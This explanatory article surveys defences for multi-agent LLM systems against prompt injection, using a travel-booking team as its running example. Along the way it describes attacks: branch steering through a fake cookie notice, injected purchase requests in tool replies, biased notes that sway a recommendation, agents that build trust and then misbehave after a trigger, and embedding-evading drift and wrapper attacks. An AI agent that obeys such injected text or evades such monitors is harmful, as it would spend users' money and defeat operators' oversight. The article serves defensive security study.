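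A wrong judgement can also lead to a wrong action if the plan contains a choice. Suppose the privileged model plans to book whichever hotel the quarantined model prefers. The notes can't add a new booking, but they can affect which of two planned bookings the assistant makes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to prepare for many possible situations, and an average plan had about 40 branches. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent followed the branch for closing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site.

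Labels can help here if they cover choices as well as values. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of two-model agents, finds that labels that follow only the data are not enough for every plan that branches. CaMeL's strict mode, designed to close this gap, also labels anything that depends on an untrusted choice. In the hotel example, both bookings would then be untrusted, and the assistant would have to ask the traveller. This would protect the traveller's money, although the assistant would still recommend the wrong hotel.

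### Delay, approvals and adoption

Two models and a detailed plan take more computation than one model working step by step. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent in the median task. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails, based on one to two seconds per request to GPT-4. A system could shorten the wait by reading the emails in parallel or by using a small, fast model as the quarantined model, since extracting an address is easier than writing a plan.

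For some kinds of work, quarantine limits what an assistant can do as well as slowing it down. An assistant can't simply carry out the tasks listed in an email if its planner isn't allowed to read the email. Screen-based work is also difficult, and Foerster and colleagues' system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

Companies have started to use the idea. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, a vendor's account of its own system, describes extending Willison's pattern to several agents with different levels of clearance, for a product that approves and denies access requests. According to Kolluri and colleagues, agents more commonly ask a person to confirm important actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, can read files without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

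Willison expects users to tire of frequent approval requests and start clicking "OK" without reading. Approval also works better for some mistakes than for others. A careful user may notice that the assistant is about to email a stranger, but a traveller asked to approve a room at the Harbour will probably see only a sensible hotel at a reasonable price, because the notes have already influenced the recommendation.

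## Analysing trust relationships between agents

An approval step protects payments only if every payment goes through it, and in a team of agents it is easy to overlook a route that bypasses it. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, text from a database led an agent to email an outsider because that agent treated everything its supervisor wrote as an instruction. An operator can look for such routes in advance by drawing the team as a graph. Every agent, data store and outside source is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to any node that accepts information or instructions from it.

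### From a web page to a payment

Suppose the travel assistant is a team of four agents. A web reader collects hotel pages, a summariser condenses them along with emails from hotels, a planner chooses a hotel, and a payments agent pays the deposit.

| From | To | What the receiver accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Web reader | Any text |
| Hotels' emails | Summariser | Any text |
| Web reader | Summariser | Extracts from the pages |
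| Web reader | Planner | Prices and dates |
| Summariser | Planner | A summary of each hotel |
| Traveller | Planner | Instructions and a budget |
| Planner | Payments agent | Orders to pay |

Three routes lead from outside text to a payment:

1. web pages → web reader → planner → payments agent
2. web pages → web reader → summariser → planner → payments agent
3. hotels' emails → summariser → planner → payments agent

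The link from the planner to the payments agent is the only one on all three routes, so a check there covers them all. Blocking web pages would not stop attacks that arrive by email.

The check can be an ordinary program. It accepts an order only if the operator has verified the hotel, the bank account matches the one on file, and the amount is within the traveller's budget. The result doesn't depend on whether any email looks suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making each email look harmless. But the account numbers on file must not come from the web reader, because untrusted pages would then influence the check as well as the order.

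The answer also depends on the graph being complete. If the payments agent opens the hotel's emailed invoice to copy the account number, this adds an arrow from hotels' emails straight to the payments agent, creating a fourth route that avoids the planner. The operator would then have to move the check from before the payments agent to after it, just before the bank.

Even with a complete graph, this check protects only the money, not the choice between the Harbour and the Station.

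### No more trust than the least trusted input

Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, argued that a model deserves no more trust than its least trusted input, much as *CaMeLoT* treats single values. If T(A) is the trust in node A, the rule for an agent B is

T(B) = min T(A), over every A with an arrow to B.

Applying the rule along the arrows gives the planner and the payments agent the same low trust as a stranger's web page, however reliable the traveller is. In one of Brauchler's examples, a shopping assistant gets the forecast from a weather service, and the reply includes a request to buy a hundred copies of a book. The software should withdraw the assistant's ability to buy anything while text like that is in the context.

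The talk also suggests two ways to find such problems. One is to draw up a table of every source of input against every place the model's output goes, and to record in each cell the damage an attacker could do. The other is to imagine that an attacker has replaced every model that reads untrusted data. An attacker who replaced the summariser, for example, could write any summary but could not order a payment directly. This reasoning also covers cumulative attacks, because it does not depend on how the attacker corrupted the summariser.

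However, the rule only lowers trust, so applying it literally would stop the planner from ordering any payment. The check on the payment link restores trust in three facts (the hotel, the account and the amount) but in nothing else the planner writes.

### Scoring each message

Other researchers try to measure trust from what agents write. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score messages on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. Their method, A-Trust, derives these scores from a model's attention as it processes the message, rather than by prompting the model to rate it.

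A separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the message after a description of the task and the earlier conversation. For each attention head in each layer, the system calculates the geometric mean of the attention that the last token gives to the message's n tokens:

(α₁ · α₂ · … · αₙ)^(1/n).

Averaging over layers leaves one number for each of the 32 heads. Six logistic regressions, one per dimension, use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message violates that dimension. He and colleagues trained them on more than 20,000 messages, and each bad message had exactly one kind of fault. The system blocks a message if any probability exceeds its threshold. It sends doubtful factual claims to another model with access to Google Search, because a single threshold for accuracy would wrongly flag about a third of acceptable messages.

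The system also keeps a record for each agent. If it flags more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent.

In tests on four attacks and three network shapes, A-Trust flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages and 7% to 10% of messages in unattacked runs. One attack intercepts messages and rewrites them so that the group refuses its task. On physics questions, with four agents that all read one another's messages, A-Trust cut this attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%, and to 1.4% when the system could also remove agents. The other three attacks, which aim to cause wrong answers, raised the error rate from 39.6% to between 63.9% and 74.5%. A-Trust lowered it to between 46.8% and 49.1%.

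Scoring a message takes 0.41 seconds, compared with 11.71 seconds when GPT-4o rates it. The paper reports that accuracy falls by less than 2% when there is no attack, but its results show error rates rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

A-Trust would probably pass all forty guest notes. Each is true, relevant and clearly written, and the training examples of bias are social stereotypes, which have little in common with a one-sided choice of facts. The agent's record wouldn't help either, because it counts violations and the forty messages contain none. Scoring messages one at a time has the same weakness as filtering them one at a time, even if the system stores the scores for months.

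### Cutting off suspicious agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for compromised agents by analysing the whole group. After each round of discussion, the system converts every agent's past and present messages into embeddings and arranges them on a graph of which agents write to which. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents it reads and the messages they sent. The network then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker or has already adopted the attacker's claims. The system deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, which stops their messages from reaching others but still lets them read.

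The experiments measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds. When DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star network answered common-sense questions under attack, G-Safeguard reduced this share from 74.4% to 29.1%. A detector trained on groups of eight also worked on larger groups, reducing the share from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65 agents. But when the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes.

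Another team later adapted the method to a recommendation system in which agents represent users and items. According to *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), the adapted method reduced contamination among the user agents in every case.

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and Wang and colleagues note that it acts only after some agents have been compromised. It can also cut off honest agents. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a later detector, which in the paper's tests always labels the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. In a group with one attacker, that rule would silence at least two honest agents.

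G-Safeguard uses each agent's history and neighbours, so it might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single message. But it has to learn that pattern from examples, and a web reader that passes on forty true compliments writes much like any other web reader. If most of the team already favours the Harbour, the agent that mentions the Station's new lift may stand out instead.

### Following each claim back to its source

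*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assesses trust at the level of individual claims. The system sits between the agents and splits each message into the smallest statements that can be checked separately. It compares each statement with a lineage graph, which records earlier claims, who made them, and which claims support or contradict one another.

A claim that follows from confirmed ones is green and goes through. A claim that contradicts confirmed ones is red, and the system returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence. Anything else, including most new information, is yellow. In speed mode, yellow claims go through tagged as unverified. In balanced mode, the system uses a knowledge base and a language model to check yellow claims from influential agents, such as one that combines the others' work. In strict mode, it checks all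 yellow claims.

The researchers planted one false claim in each task and ran the tasks on three software frameworks for agent teams. In some runs, they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table shows averages across all frameworks and attack types, with costs given per successful task.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
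|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter on whole messages (AGrail) | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Lineage graph, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The defence was weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. On the LangGraph framework, the speed mode kept the false claim out of only 58.3% of results when the claim was presented as company policy. Labels also did little unless the system acted on them. When the researchers turned off blocking but kept the checks, the share of clean results fell to 3.1%, about the same as with no defence.

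Xie and colleagues also give a rule of thumb for when an error will grow. Let β be the chance that a claim passes along a link in one round, δ the chance that an agent drops it, and ρ(A) the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix that records the links. A small error initially grows if

β · ρ(A) > δ.

For six agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 5. For a hub that exchanges messages with five others, it is √5, or about 2.24. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the error grows in the first network, where βρ(A) is 0.5, and fades in the second, where it is 0.22. This rule helps to predict false consensus but is little help in judging whether a payment is safe. The four-agent travel team has no loops, so its ρ(A) is zero, but a single wrong account number can still reach the payments agent.

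The strict mode would probably confirm all forty guest notes, because it checks whether each claim is true, and they all are. It also has nothing to check when the summariser leaves out the Station's new lift. But the lineage graph records where each claim came from, which is the information an operator would need. A further rule could count the sources behind a recommendation and flag one that depends entirely on the Harbour's marketing agency. Xie and colleagues did not test such a rule.

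### Honest agents that relay a bias

If the summariser faithfully condenses biased notes, its summary will be biased, and a detector that rates agents may flag the summariser. G-Safeguard would then cut the summariser's links, and the planner would lose the summaries of every hotel. Replacing the summariser would not help for long, since the new one would read the same notes.

An operator can find the cause by tracing the arrows back from the biased output and removing one source at a time, as Ahad and colleagues did with stored documents. If the summary becomes balanced without the agency's notes, the operator can keep the summariser and should reduce the agency's influence. This works best when one source supplies most of the bias.

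### Agents that earn trust before misusing it

Records of past behaviour help against agents that are bad all the time, but a patient attacker can behave well first. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed a defence for this case. Each agent has a score

T = α / (α + β),

where α grows with every safe action and β with every unsafe one. Unsafe actions count for much more. A small model screens each instruction, and doubtful ones go to a jury of other agents, whose votes count in proportion to their own trust and confidence. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses its connections, and a copy with an empty memory takes over its role.

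The researchers tested DynaTrust on programming teams in which some agents misbehaved only after a trigger. It stopped 92.4% of attacks, compared with 48.7% for AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately. A policy of isolating any agent after one failed check stopped 94.8%, but the teams then completed only 66.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust.

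The tolerance that keeps those tasks running also gives an attacker time. In a 100-turn run with 20 attacks, the agent's score dropped after an attack at turn 7, but the system didn't isolate the agent until turn 69.

An agent with a longer record of safe actions can also take more unsafe ones before its score falls below a given threshold. Suppose an agent starts with α at 1 and β at 0, each safe action adds 1 to α, and each unsafe action adds 10 to β. After 9 safe actions, 3 unsafe ones bring the score below 0.3, but after 99 safe actions it takes 24. A system could limit this by letting old evidence expire, but the evidence of old unsafe actions would expire too.

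The problem is worse for cumulative attacks because the score counts every individually benign message as a safe action. An agent that slips a small bias into each message therefore gains trust and may end up on the jury. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that several malicious jurors could protect one another.

Agents can also build a reputation by answering test questions with known answers. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model agents' beliefs with a fuller version of the averaging formula from Berjawi and colleagues' study, giving each neighbour its own weight. The model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the beliefs that groups of agents reported. Each weight corresponds to an arrow in the trust graph, so reducing an attacker's weight should reduce its influence. Their defence has the operator regularly test the agents and set the weights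 by how well each one does. But a question like "Which hotel is better?" has no known answer, so an agent could get every test question right, favour the Harbour on questions like this, and keep its full weight.

*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the opposite approach, "never trust, always verify", which keeps checking agents even after they have passed before. This is a better model for the payment link. A planner with a thousand correct orders should face the same three checks on the next one. The operator can check every order without expelling the planner after its first mistake, the rule that made the strict policy in the DynaTrust experiment so damaging. Reputation can still help the operator decide which agent gets a job or whose work a person reviews first.

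### When three agents count as one

Suppose the planner asks three agents which of two hotels is better, each agent is right 80% of the time, and all three say the Harbour. If each hotel was equally likely to be better beforehand and the agents err independently, the odds in the Harbour's favour are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. If all three agents run on the same model and read the same summary, they may always give the same answer, whether right or wrong. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%.

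Most real cases fall between these two. If r is the average correlation between the agents' errors, the average of n agents' estimates is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. With r at 0.6, three agents are worth 1.4 and ten are worth 1.6. However many copies the operator adds, the number never exceeds 1/r, or about 1.7.

One cause of such correlation is a shared source, which an operator can find by following the arrows backwards. If every route to the three opinions starts at the same summary, they count as one piece of evidence. The other cause is a shared model. A graph of messages leaves models out, so the operator should add each one as a node with an arrow to every agent that runs on it. Wording that sways one copy of a model will usually sway the others, as Boix-Adsera and Tessler's tuned prompts show.

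Calling an agent a reviewer doesn't make it independent. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice in the first agent's instructions in each of six frameworks. In five of them the error reached every agent, even though some of those frameworks included reviewers or quality checkers. A reviewer is more useful if it runs on a different model, reads the original sources, and gives its assessment before seeing those of the other agents. For the payment check, a fixed rule that no web page can influence is better still.

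### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these defences were tested against attackers who made no effort to evade them. He et al. discuss two ways to evade A-Trust, writing messages that score well and behaving well before attacking, but test neither. They argue that the agents' records would expose a patient attacker. Under their own rule, though, an agent with 20 clean queries could send a bad message in each of the next 16 before its record exceeded 80%, even if the system flagged every one. Until then, the message filter would be the only protection. Xie et al. say that attackers who react to the defence are outside the scope of their study. Neither system seems to have a published test against adaptive attackers.

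Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) examine G-Safeguard in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, which begins with a short proof. Suppose a detector accepts messages with a score of zero or more, gives every benign message at least γ, and never changes its score by more than L per unit of distance between embeddings. It must then accept any message within γ/L of a benign one. If γ is 2 and L is 4, that distance is 0.5. Training on obvious attacks can make γ large, so subtle attacks can be further from benign messages and still be accepted. An individually benign message used in an attack may be at distance zero, in which case the detector has to accept it.

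They then built three attacks that keep this distance small. In slow drift, the attacker starts by agreeing with the right answer and moves towards the wrong one over several rounds. The wrapper attack adds a short instruction to a long, sensible message. The third attack causes disagreement among honest agents so that no message looks unusual. The table shows how often groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents answered general-knowledge questions correctly. GUARDIAN is another detector that uses embeddings.

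| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Slow drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

G-Safeguard doubled accuracy under the obvious attack but added only 6.8 points under slow drift, and under the wrapper attack the group did better with no defence. However, on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, G-Safeguard raised average accuracy across the three subtle attacks from 80.6% to 89.3%.

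The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which blocks or discounts a message if the probabilities its author gave to alternative tokens indicate uncertainty about the wording. None of the three attacks was designed to defeat this defence, so it has not been tested against an adaptive attack either. It would probably do little against the guest notes, since an agent can repeat a true compliment with high confidence.

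Detection also became harder as the discussion went on, because honest agents began to repeat the attacker's points. The useful signal had faded after one round in a fully connected group but lasted for three in a chain, which favours defences that act before a message spreads.

Abedini and colleagues report that their trust weights hold up against adaptive attackers if the operator chooses the model's parameters well. This is encouraging for tasks where the operator can test agents on known answers, but the operator can rarely do that when the task is to choose between hotels.

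An attacker can't get past the payment check by rewording a message, because that doesn't change which accounts are on file. They have to find a connection that the operator left off the graph. Likely candidates are a shared folder, an old entry in memory, an error message that one agent's tool returns to another, or an employee who pastes an email into the planner's instructions. The operator can close many of these by having the software refuse any connection that is not on the graph. The operator also needs to update the graph whenever someone adds a tool or an agent starts a helper, since either can open a new route to the payments agent.
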